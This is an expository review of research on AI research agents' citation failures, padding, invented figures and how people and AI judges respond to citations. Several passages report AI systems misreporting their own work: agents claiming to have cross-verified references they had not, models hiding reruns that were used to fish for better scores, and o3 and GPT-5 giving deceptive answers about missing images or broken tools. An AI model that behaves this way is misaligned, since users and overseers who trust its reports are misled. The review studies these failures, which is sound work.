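Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether the main conclusions in newer systems' reports went further than the cited sources, taken together, supported. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, another collected evidence that limited or contradicted it, and an AI judge scored the mismatch from 1 to 5. Conclusions that scored 3 or more counted as materially overstated. These made up 23 to 32% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45 to 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93% from Gemini's deep research agent.

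The standard is strict because an agent told to look for qualifications will usually find some, and every summary leaves some out. The two GPT models opened more of their cited pages and overstated less, but a comparison of four models from two companies can't show that opening the pages was the reason.

Less than 2% of each commercial system's conclusions scored a 5, the score that includes pure invention, so the cited documents nearly always contained something in favour of the conclusion. Onweller and colleagues found much lower support, but both results can be true if the evidence for a sentence is often in the reference list but not in the source linked beside it.

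### The right source under the wrong claim

An audit of full trajectories can separate these cases. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the searches and summaries of five commercial agents and one open-source agent from what their web interfaces displayed. They split the text into single claims and checked each cited claim against its sources. If those sources did not support the claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They counted the claim as a misattribution if another retrieved document supported it, and as a fabrication (an invented claim, not an invented source) if none did.

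Between 10 and 15% of claims were fabrications and between 7 and 21% were misattributions, depending on the agent. OpenAI's agent had 14.6% fabrications and 7.5% misattributions, while the open-source agent, from Salesforce, had 10.6% and 21.4%. For Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, the two rates total 22 to 23%, but the split differs. The split affects how a report can be repaired, because a misattributed claim can be relinked to the right page, which is already in the log, while a fabricated claim has no page to link to.

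The audit also offers some support for the overload explanation. The agents used far less of what they retrieved late in a run, even when the late results were more relevant. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the points that appeared in only a few passages, compared with 74% of those that appeared in many. An agent can therefore easily retrieve a rare but important objection and then leave it out.

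Early mistakes sometimes became the basis for later steps. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. But at most 1.8% of planned steps relied on something an agent had made up earlier.

These rates are for hard cases. Zhan and colleagues kept the 75 questions on which two other agents had done worst, and added 25 that they had altered to have no answer. Their automatic checker was right about 95% of the time on a standard set of general claims and 87% on scientific ones, so its errors could account for a good part of a 10% fabrication rate. A claim would also look invented if it came from a page that the agent read but its web interface did not display.

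### Citations added after the claim

A page can support a claim without being where the claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a language model that is asked for the capital of Germany and knows the answer from training. Suppose it receives one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. It may answer from memory and then cite the first document because it agrees, or the second because it contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues call both kinds of citation post-rationalization. The citation to the first document is correct, and a reader cannot tell from the page that the model did not get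 its answer there.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues treat all citations added afterwards as unfaithful, which seems too sweeping. Anthropic's citation agent also adds citations to finished text, but other agents wrote that text from notes on the same documents, so a claim may well have come from the source the citation agent finds for it.

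Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model that cites its documents directly also post-rationalizes. They used Command R+, which Cohere built for answering from documents. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a few words of a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different document and asked again. Those words alone don't support the statement, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore them. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

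The 57% figure is the success rate of one kind of trap, apparently counted only where the model repeated its earlier statement. The paper's summary describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but the figure does not measure what share of ordinary citations the model added after the fact.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited. The model cited 79 to 90% of these after the planting, but it had cited all of them before, so this count alone does not show that the planted words caused the citations.

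Planting words in relevant but uncited documents moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as one citation in seven, though the combined rate is closer to one in eight. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead, even though it still had the Ledger article.

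Three search agents were trained from this model with rewards for correct final answers, regardless of which passage they cited. Their rates on the same test were similar to the model's, and one agent did slightly worse.

Khan and Bhuyan concede another reading. The doctored passage does contain the planted words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages might be following its instructions when it cites that one. A change in citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the right passage and then chosen the citation by a cruder process, such as matching words.

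Some evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, uses a cruder process. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts controlled whether it cited the document. When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", changing the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The decision to cite therefore seems to depend heavily on whether a name in the question also appears in the document, and to be partly separate from how the model produces the answer. Large agents working with documents longer than one sentence may behave differently.

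An agent can find a supporting page before or after it writes the sentence that cites it. The order hardly matters to a reader who wants to verify a single fact, but it matters more to one who takes the reference list as a sign of how the agent reached its view. An agent that starts from a remembered answer and looks for pages that support it will find them for most widely held opinions, including false ones, and its report can leave out the pages that contradict the answer.

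### How a page's layout affects its share of the citations

Often several pages support the same claim equally well, and the agent has to choose which to cite. Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of such documents from the recorded searches of a GPT-5.4 agent. They had another model rewrite one document of each pair, once as continuous prose and once as structured text with headings, lists or tables. They then put each version into the recorded search, left everything else unchanged, and had GPT-5.4 write the answer again.

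The structured version received an average of 0.5 more citations per answer, about a sixth more, while the total number of citations did not rise. In one pair, both pages came from the same publisher and covered a rule that passports must be valid for six more months. The answers never cited the rewritten page when it was in prose but cited it three or four times when it was structured. They cited the other page every time.

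It remains unclear whether structure helps a page get cited. The estimated gain was 4.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 10.4. Ranking high in the search results also seems to matter less than the raw numbers suggest. The agent cited 85% of the documents that first appeared in first place and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth, but search engines rank better pages higher. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of two matched documents, the difference was about 8 points in the main experiment and zero in a second one.

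Chance also affects which pages the model cites. When it wrote an answer again from the same material, its decision whether to cite a given page changed about one time in seven. A typical answer in the original searches had 29 citations but cited only six different documents. The number of times an answer cites a page is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer relied on it.

### Scholars who copy references

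People also cite papers that they have not read. *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2002) used misprints in citations to estimate how often this happens. A famous physics paper from 1973 had about 4,300 citations, and 196 of them contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two authors are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the other 151 misprints probably came from authors who had copied the reference from another paper. Even if all 45 authors who introduced a new misprint had consulted the original, they were only 23% of the 196. A mathematical model of how misprints spread gave a final estimate that about 20% of citing authors had consulted the original.

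Two years later Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, extended the method to twelve well-known papers and concluded that authors copy 70 to 90% of their references from other papers. Critics objected that copying a reference does not mean the author hasn't read the paper. A scholar may read a paper carefully and then copy its page numbers from another list to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury still thought it most natural to assume that the copiers had not read the paper, but conceded that they could not prove this rigorously.

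## Padding, invented precision and claims of work not done

A report with flawless references can still look more thorough than it is. It may repeat itself, survey a whole field for a user who wanted a decision, give exact figures that nobody measured, or describe checks that the agent never made. Checking every link can miss these problems because such passages often cite nothing.

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the AI Agent Team at the phone maker Oppo classified the failures in about 1,000 reports and found examples of padding, invented precision and claims of work not done.

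### Fourteen kinds of failure

The team's benchmark, FINDER, takes the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench and turns each into a detailed assignment. One original question was how the need for closure, a dislike of ambiguity, affects whether people accept misinformation. The FINDER version requires a paper of at least 6,000 words with sections for methodology and results and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. Experts also wrote a checklist for each assignment, with 419 items in total.

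The team used five language models from different companies to help build DEFT, a taxonomy of the failures. The models read the records of nine agents' work, then described and labelled what had gone wrong in each. The team merged similar labels until 51 remained, then grouped these into 14 types. In each of three rounds, three experts independently labelled a sample of the records and discussed their disagreements to sharpen the definitions.

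Failures in writing the report made up 38.8% of the total, failures in retrieval 33.1% and failures in reasoning 28.1%. The most common of the 14 types, at 18.95%, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning invented methods, data or cases that imitate scholarly rigour. Padding, or "redundant content piling", made up 2.5%. These are shares of all failures, so they don't show what share of reports contained inventions or padding. The coders also inferred purpose from the text, which isn't enough to establish that the fabrication was strategic.

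The assignments probably raised the share of inventions. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that can only search the web cannot conduct. It has to either admit this or make up the interviews. The test is fair because real users also ask for impossible things, but an agent may invent less when it can answer the question.

The AI coders also made mistakes. In one analysis that the team published as an example, Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the inventions in a report on Obsidian, a note-taking program. It labels two events dated July 2025 as false "future events", although the team's paper came out that December. The analysis also includes the claim that Obsidian has no core plugin called Bases, but Obsidian released one that year. Gemini apparently treated anything more recent than its training data as made up. Human experts agreed closely with an AI coder when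 the team compared them (0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that comparison covered only two agents and the three broad groups of failure, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the coders recognized inventions.

DEFT is a rough measure, but it can rank systems differently from scores for report quality. The team converts the number of failures in 100 tasks, E, into a score of 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°), so the number of failures can be calculated from the score. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 20.28 for the writing stage, which corresponds to 87 failures. OpenAI's o3 agent had 71 and Gemini's agent had 29. Yet an AI judge that compared the reports for depth, readability and similar qualities ranked Kimi K2 second, behind Gemini and ahead of o3.

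### Repetition and breadth

A user asked OpenManus, an open-source agent, for a report of at least 10,000 words on AI-generated content in school classrooms. The agent summarized the same policy guidelines from UNESCO and the OECD three times, making the same points in slightly different words. It used them to justify the framework in the methodology chapter, to support a proposal in the results, and to argue for training teachers in the discussion.

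Readers assume that the points in a results chapter come from research. Here the agent had run no surveys, interviews or case studies, and the chapter repeated the guidelines that the reader had already seen. The required length gave the agent a reason to repeat itself. An agent can have other reasons too, because people and AI judges often prefer longer answers and training can make its answers longer.

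An agent can also pad a report because it planned too many chapters. Perplexity's agent planned 11 for a review of 20 years of research on protecting carbon steel from corrosion. The review was supposed to use statistics from literature databases, but the agent could not get into the databases. It kept all 11 chapters and filled them with text of its own. The agent had chosen the headings before it knew what it would find, so a reader could wrongly infer from the long table of contents that it had found enough material for every heading.

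An agent can also offer breadth in place of a judgement. Another user wanted a ranking of the ten leading research groups in quantum networks. An agent called AFM explained in detail how to produce such a ranking, including criteria and weights, but named no groups. Readers tend to assume that a writer who lists many criteria or options has weighed them against each other, but listing them is much easier, and an agent can do it without knowing which ones matter.

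The newest models still have trouble with this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a model may not fix these problems by reviewing its own draft.

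In an earlier round of the same project, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many samples of Epoch's style. The model produced a chart too crowded to communicate effectively, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one. A dense chart looks like the product of a lot of analysis, but deciding what to leave out is part of the analysis, and the model left that to the reader. The round covered only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and used one organization's standards, so the scores may not carry over to other kinds of work.

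### A deletion test for padding

Long reports are often long for good reasons. Someone who asks for the specifications of 25 tablets needs 25 entries. A review of medical trials may describe ten that all found the same thing, because ten trials support a conclusion better than one.

One way to tell useful length from padding is to delete a passage and ask whether any conclusion changes, or loses some of its support. Suppose a school asks whether it should replace its gas boiler with a heat pump this year, and the report contains this invented paragraph:

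> Heating is an important consideration for any school. Heat pumps have spread quickly in Norway, Japan and France. The installer found that the radiators in the north wing are too small to work with a heat pump. Replacing them would cost £40,000, and the school has £15,000. The size of the radiators is therefore a key factor to consider. The installer did not inspect the gym. Overall, the heat pump gets a feasibility score of 7.3 out of 10. The school should keep its boiler until it renovates the north wing.

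The first two sentences can be cut without changing the advice or the reasons for it. The one about Norway, Japan and France is about heat pumps and may well be true, but it has no bearing on this school's decision. The installer's finding has to stay because it is the only reason to replace the radiators, and the costs have to stay because they explain why the school should wait. The "key factor" sentence only repeats the installer's finding.

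The sentence about the gym is a less obvious case. The advice would be the same without it, but the reader would assume that the installer had inspected the whole building and might rely too heavily on the survey, so it stays. The feasibility score can go because nothing explains how anyone calculated it, and 7.3 out of 10 seems to favour the heat pump that the paragraph advises against. Four of the eight sentences remain.

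Whether a sentence is padding depends on the question and the reader. If the school had asked where heat pumps are common, the sentence about Norway would be most of the answer. Some readers may need a definition that an engineer could skip. When a report makes the same point twice, each copy will seem unnecessary while the other is still there, so one should be deleted before the other is tested.

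The test doesn't detect fabricated claims. If the agent had made up a claim that the heat pump would raise the school's bills by 12.4%, deleting it would weaken the case for waiting, so the claim would pass.

### Exact figures

The Oppo team's main example of invented content comes from an essay by Kimi K2 on three investors: Warren Buffett, Charlie Munger and the Chinese entrepreneur Duan Yongping. The assignment asked for authoritative data. The model wrote that Duan's family fund had earned an audited annual return of 30.2% in US dollars between 2003 and 2023, and compared this with a global stock index. It also wrote that he had built a $60 million position in Apple within six weeks, based on a forecast that 350 million wealthy Chinese people would each spend $1,000 on a smartphone every 30 months.

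People who guess usually round, so 30.2% looks like a measurement where "about 30%" would look like an estimate. The word "audited" implies that an accountant checked the figure. But a model can add the decimal or the word when nobody has measured or checked anything. The Oppo team concluded that the return was probably invented, since Duan is a private investor whose detailed results are generally not public.

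A reader can sometimes catch such figures with simple arithmetic. At 30.2% a year, money grows almost 200-fold in 20 years, which would be an extraordinary record for any investor. The 350 million wealthy people would be about a quarter of China's population. Such results are a good reason to look for the source of the numbers, though they don't prove that the model made them up.

An exact figure can also come from a real calculation with a poor input. Gemini's agent estimated the size of the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which metro trains draw current. It assumed that each train needs new strips about six times a year, a rate taken from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. It also cited a 2023 paper on how these strips wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but didn't use it to adjust the rate. The estimate can't be more reliable than this assumed replacement rate,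 even if it looks precise.

Such errors may be more common than failures to find the evidence. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) tested nine leading models on tasks that combine many sources with long chains of calculation. Retrieval failures accounted for 12 to 14% of errors, while more than 70% were failures of derivation (the steps from the evidence to the answer) or calibration (roughly, how well the model's confidence fits the evidence). The tasks were designed to require long derivations, so derivation and calibration failures would probably make up a smaller share of errors on simpler questions.

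### Methods and checks that exist only in the text

In another FINDER task, the user asked for a report on AI-based psychological counselling based only on original research papers. The agent supplied 24 references and wrote that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements." Several links were inaccessible or pointed to nonexistent PubMed Central entries, and some of the real papers were reviews or commentaries, which the user had excluded.

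A statement like this does more damage than an ordinary error. Readers take it to mean that someone has already done the checking, so they are less likely to do it themselves.

Some of these claims are easy to check against the rest of the report. MiroFlow, an open-source agent, wrote that its report covered more than 25 tablet models, but its tables listed 14. Other claims can be checked by looking for details that real work would produce. MiroThinker, another open-source agent, mentioned a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to see how much the result changes. Its report didn't include how the inputs varied or the range of results, which anyone who had run the simulation could have provided.

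Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its analysis of the Obsidian report, suggested that such passages appear because the agent treated the user's request for interviews as an instruction to write in the style of a report based on interviews, with phrases such as "some users report". This is one language model's guess about another system, but it fits how these models learn, since their training data includes many research reports with methods sections.

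When agents can run experiments, a write-up can mislead even if the agent did the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better training technique. Both models struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its log, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and for only some measurements. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

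Both models also described their techniques in great detail, though the techniques did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had built on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. But a reader who sees a mechanism described in detail next to a higher score will wrongly assume that the mechanism caused the improvement, unless they know about the reruns.

An agent can also report its experiment openly but misinterpret the results. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second run with a higher limit would probably have exposed the mistake.

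### Answers about material the model never received

It is usually hard to tell from a finished report whether the agent had the material it discusses. Researchers can ensure that it didn't by removing the material in advance. Any specific answer about the material must then be a guess or an invention.

OpenAI reported several tests of this kind in its system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanied the model in August 2025. In one, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. In another, it disabled the model's browsing tools or made them return errors. In a third, it gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, such as missing network access. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what the model had done.

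| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle | 47% | 17% |

When its browser was broken, o3 misled the user in most of its responses. This matters more for research assistants than the best-known result, which is for o3 with missing images and is often quoted as 86.7%, and OpenAI sold a deep research agent based on o3.

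OpenAI says it achieved the large improvement in GPT-5 by training the model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, including ones with broken tools and missing content, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. The tests in the table closely resemble that training. On AbstentionBench, an outside collection of questions that have no proper answer, the share that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 may therefore have learned to recognize particular kinds of missing material better than it learned to admit ignorance in general.

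Agents doing real web research also face a harder version of the browsing test. A disabled tool usually returns an error, so the model can detect the problem. The pages that reached Zhang's program without their main content came with a success code, so an agent receiving such a page would get no warning.

All of these rates come from tests designed to provoke such behavior. In a representative sample of ordinary conversations, OpenAI's automatic monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI estimates that it catches 84% of cases and that 81% of its flags are correct. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when instructed to, though it often had no relevant source to cite.

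When OpenAI reran its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it added a behaviour it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 and labelled "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Claude, reports that in an outside test the later GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. That figure is second-hand and comes from a different test, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 17%.

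## What readers and AI judges prefer in cited answers

Developers often compare versions of a research assistant by asking people or AI judges which of two answers is better. If length and footnotes sway the choice, a version can win without doing better research. Votes from a website open to anyone are the main evidence for the common claim that people like answers with more citations, even when the citations don't support the text. Researchers who compared answers about science voted differently, and AI judges differed from both groups.

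### How votes become win probabilities

Analysts usually turn votes between two answers, or pairwise comparisons, into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each language model a strength, and assumes that the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−gap), where gap = strength of A − strength of B

Equal strengths give a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. A program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes.

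A vote doesn't show why the voter preferred an answer, but analysts can estimate how features of the answers relate to winning. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organization did this for Chatbot Arena, its public site for comparing chatbots. For each pair, LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra words produce a larger value when the other answer has 20 words than when it has 500. It then rescaled these values to have a standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary, of 1. The model estimates a coefficient for this feature and adds it to the gap for each standard deviation by which A is longer than B.

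The coefficient for length in Chatbot Arena was 0.249. If two answers are otherwise equal, the longer one's chance of winning is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. The same advantage matters less when one answer is clearly better, raising an 80% chance of winning to about 84%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all 0.031 or less, so formatting mattered far less than length.

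These coefficients describe which answers won, but they don't prove that length caused the wins. As LMSYS points out, longer answers may also be better. The number of words or links in one standard deviation depends on how much the answers on a site vary, so coefficients from different sites are only roughly comparable.

### The public's votes in Search Arena

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to answers with citations. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes through a public website. Visitors from 136 countries asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for one.

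| One standard deviation more of | Coefficient | Chance of winning if otherwise equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |

The last two rows come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations. An AI model split the answers into claims and judged whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Irrelevant citations were about as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones, and contradicting citations had no clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and may be swayed by the mere presence of a citation.

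They also describe their analysis as purely correlational, and there are at least two other possible explanations for these numbers. One is that voters simply preferred longer answers. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it tends to have more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones, and both coefficients would be positive even if nobody looked at the citations. The paper seems to estimate the coefficients for length and citations separately, which leaves this possibility open. Even so, the result gives no sign that voters penalized irrelevant citations.

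The other is that citations can accompany real work. Perplexity's Sonar Pro model won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to use more search material and 57.6% at its normal setting. It also cited more sources at the higher setting. Voters may have preferred the better-informed answer and paid no attention to the number of links. (The same change made no clear difference for OpenAI's GPT-4o.)

The preferences also depended on the type of question and the source cited. For simple factual questions, the length coefficient fell to 0.156, which gives the longer answer a 54% chance of winning. The link between citations and winning was strongest for questions that called for analysis and unclear for practical guidance, such as help fixing a program. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles are broad and often lag behind the news.

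The answers were also much shorter than research reports, averaging about 170 words for factual questions and 390 for analysis, and typically had four to seven citations. A preference for seven citations over four may not hold for reports with 40 or 100.

### Experiments that add references to the same text

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured the effect of references separately from answer quality by showing 4,927 American adults AI search answers that were the same except for their references. Some participants saw no references, while others saw references that were sometimes valid and sometimes broken or invented. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid references had as much effect as valid ones.

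The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree. The effect was clear for three of the nine questions, those about jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and government policy on inflation. It was not clear for vaccines, climate change or gun control, perhaps because people already had firm views on them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Participants chose whether to check, so checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

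Both experiments support the idea that references can make readers trust an answer more than the references justify. But the experiments measured trust in single answers, and a reader who trusts an answer more because it has references may not prefer ten references to five.

### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The first votes came from 102 researchers, mostly PhD students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. In each comparison, the two models received the same 30 passages from papers and wrote their answers as plain text, so neither could win by searching more widely or adding headings.

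Here the number of citations hardly mattered. Its coefficient was 0.039, which gives an answer with more citations a 51% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The coefficient for length was 0.141, which gives a longer answer a 54% chance. In a sample of 3,000 votes, supporting citations raised the chance of winning to 54%, while irrelevant or contradicting ones lowered it to 46%. These voters, unlike those in Search Arena, seem to have noticed bad citations.

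Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined 12,249 SciArena comparisons in more detail. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which 31 PhD-level annotators judged answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The annotators in both datasets had access to the cited sources. Hou and colleagues estimated the effects of all the features together so that they would not, for example, mistake an effect of citations for an effect of length.

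They also measured the variety of citations separately from their number, using Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a particular source. An answer that cites six papers once each scores 2.6. Citing each paper twice doubles the number of citations but leaves the score unchanged. An answer with six citations, five of them to the same paper, scores only 0.65.

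The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to or took from an answer's chance of winning. It also includes results from four AI judges that compared the same answers.

| One standard deviation more of | Researchers, SciArena | AI judges, SciArena | Researchers, ResearchQA | AI judges, ResearchQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of cited sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +0.3 to +8.8 |
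| Number of citations | −3.5 | −12.8 to +1.4 | −6.5 | −2.3 to +1.5 |
| Mismatches with the reference list | not measured | not measured | −10.1 | −2.3 to +1.2 |
| Length | −1.2 (unclear) | 0.0 to +11.1 | +21.4 | +2.0 to +11.2 |
| Content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | +9.2 to +18.0 | −0.2 (unclear) | +0.7 to +7.2 |

Hou and colleagues summarize the human results as a preference for more diverse citations but fewer overall. The preference for fewer applies to answers with the same variety, where an extra citation mostly means citing the same papers again. Researchers apparently preferred six papers cited once each to six cited twice each. An answer that cites twelve different papers has both more citations and more variety, and the result doesn't show that researchers would like it less than one that cites six.

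The effects in SciArena were also small. The estimated effect of variety was 1.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 3.5, so it is barely distinguishable from no effect.

The results for length are harder to interpret. In SciArena, researchers showed no clear preference for longer answers but did prefer answers containing information the other answer lacked. This is consistent with readers valuing extra information but not padding. In ResearchQA, by contrast, length had the largest effect of any feature, at 21.4 points, and unique content had none.

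Hou and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the annotators, the way votes were collected and the answers compared. It could also matter that ResearchQA always compares the same two models. If one of them tends to write answers that are both longer and better, an effect of quality can look like an effect of length. SciArena has 23 models in this analysis, so a model's general quality can be estimated separately. The other ResearchQA figures have the same weakness, and they are also uncertain because there are only 169 comparisons.

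One of these figures is the penalty for mismatches between an answer's numbered citations and its reference list. A mismatch is a citation with no entry in the list, or an entry that the text never cites. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches lost 10.1 points with the annotators. Readers can find them without opening a source, by comparing the numbers in the text with the list.

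### How four AI judges differed from people

Hou and colleagues used four open-weight models, which anyone can download, as judges. Llama, Gemma and Qwen were general-purpose models, while Skywork had been trained specifically to compare answers. Each judge was instructed to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. But the judges received only the question and the two answers, so they could not open the sources.

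In SciArena, all four AI judges favored varied citations more than the researchers did. In ResearchQA, only Llama and Gemma clearly favored variety, and the human annotators favored it more strongly than either model. The evidence that AI judges favor varied citations more than people do therefore comes only from SciArena.

Llama, Gemma and Qwen preferred longer answers in both datasets, by about 6 to 11 points. Skywork showed no clear preference for length in either, but it strongly penalized repeated citations in SciArena, where one standard deviation more reduced its preference for an answer by 12.8 points. A model that writes long answers could therefore fall in the ranking if a developer switched the judge from Gemma to Skywork, even though its answers hadn't changed.

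When Hou and colleagues told the judges to ignore length, each judge made the same choice as before in at least 97% of cases.

None of the judges clearly penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list, although they could have found these as easily as the annotators did. Lack of access to the sources can't explain this. The judges may not have compared the numbers in the text with those in the reference list.

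Even the stronger AI judges often disagree with researchers. SciArena, by Zhao and colleagues, tested models on 2,000 votes in which the researcher had chosen a winner. The best model, OpenAI's o3, agreed with 65.1% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. When a second researcher from a similar field judged a separate sample, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the AI judges and the researchers is therefore not just a matter of taste.

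### Reference lists with deliberate errors

To find out what the judges noticed in a reference list, Hou and colleagues introduced errors into the list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the answer's text unchanged. In separate tests, they changed publication years to future years, changed them to wrong past years, shuffled the words in each title, and swapped the web links among the references.

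Wrong years and shuffled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose an answer. Swapped links reduced the likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was clear for just two of the judges.

Swapping links would cause far more trouble for a reader. Suppose an answer cites a trial of a heart drug, but the link beside its title now leads to a paper on sleep. Both papers exist, the title is correct and the link works, so the only way to be sure of the mismatch is to open the link, which the judge cannot do. The judge may sometimes notice a mismatch if the web address contains words from the title of the paper it leads to, or if it recognizes the address from its training data, but otherwise the altered reference looks as good as the original.

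A judge without access to the cited papers can't detect most unsupported citations either. It can check that a sentence about a drug cites a paper about the same drug, but not whether the paper's findings support the sentence.

Some of the larger drops may have come from judges reacting to sources that looked outdated, rather than from checking accuracy. A random past year can make a recent paper look decades old, and every judge penalized wrong past years 2.7 to 9.2 points more than future ones, although a paper from the future is obviously impossible. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) offers some support, since its AI judges favoured answers labelled as recent and rarely mentioned the date when explaining their choices. But in SciArena, Hou and colleagues found no clear preference for newer sources among their four judges, so the explanation remains uncertain.

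The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* also favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as written by an ordinary person or a language model. They seldom acknowledged such labels in their written reasons, so a developer can't rely on those reasons to find out what influenced a judge.

Hou and colleagues suggest giving judges tools to open the cited documents, which would let them catch swapped links. But a judge with access to evidence may still not follow it. In a test described in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected a database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them, which had also seen a false assessment from a supposed expert, still marked the transfer as failed.

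### Which sentences people want a source for

Readers may also care where citations appear in an answer. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one should have a citation. The sentences came from eight categories based on tags that Wikipedia's editors had added, such as "vague" or "jargon". Removing broken sentences left judgements on 2,596 pairs.

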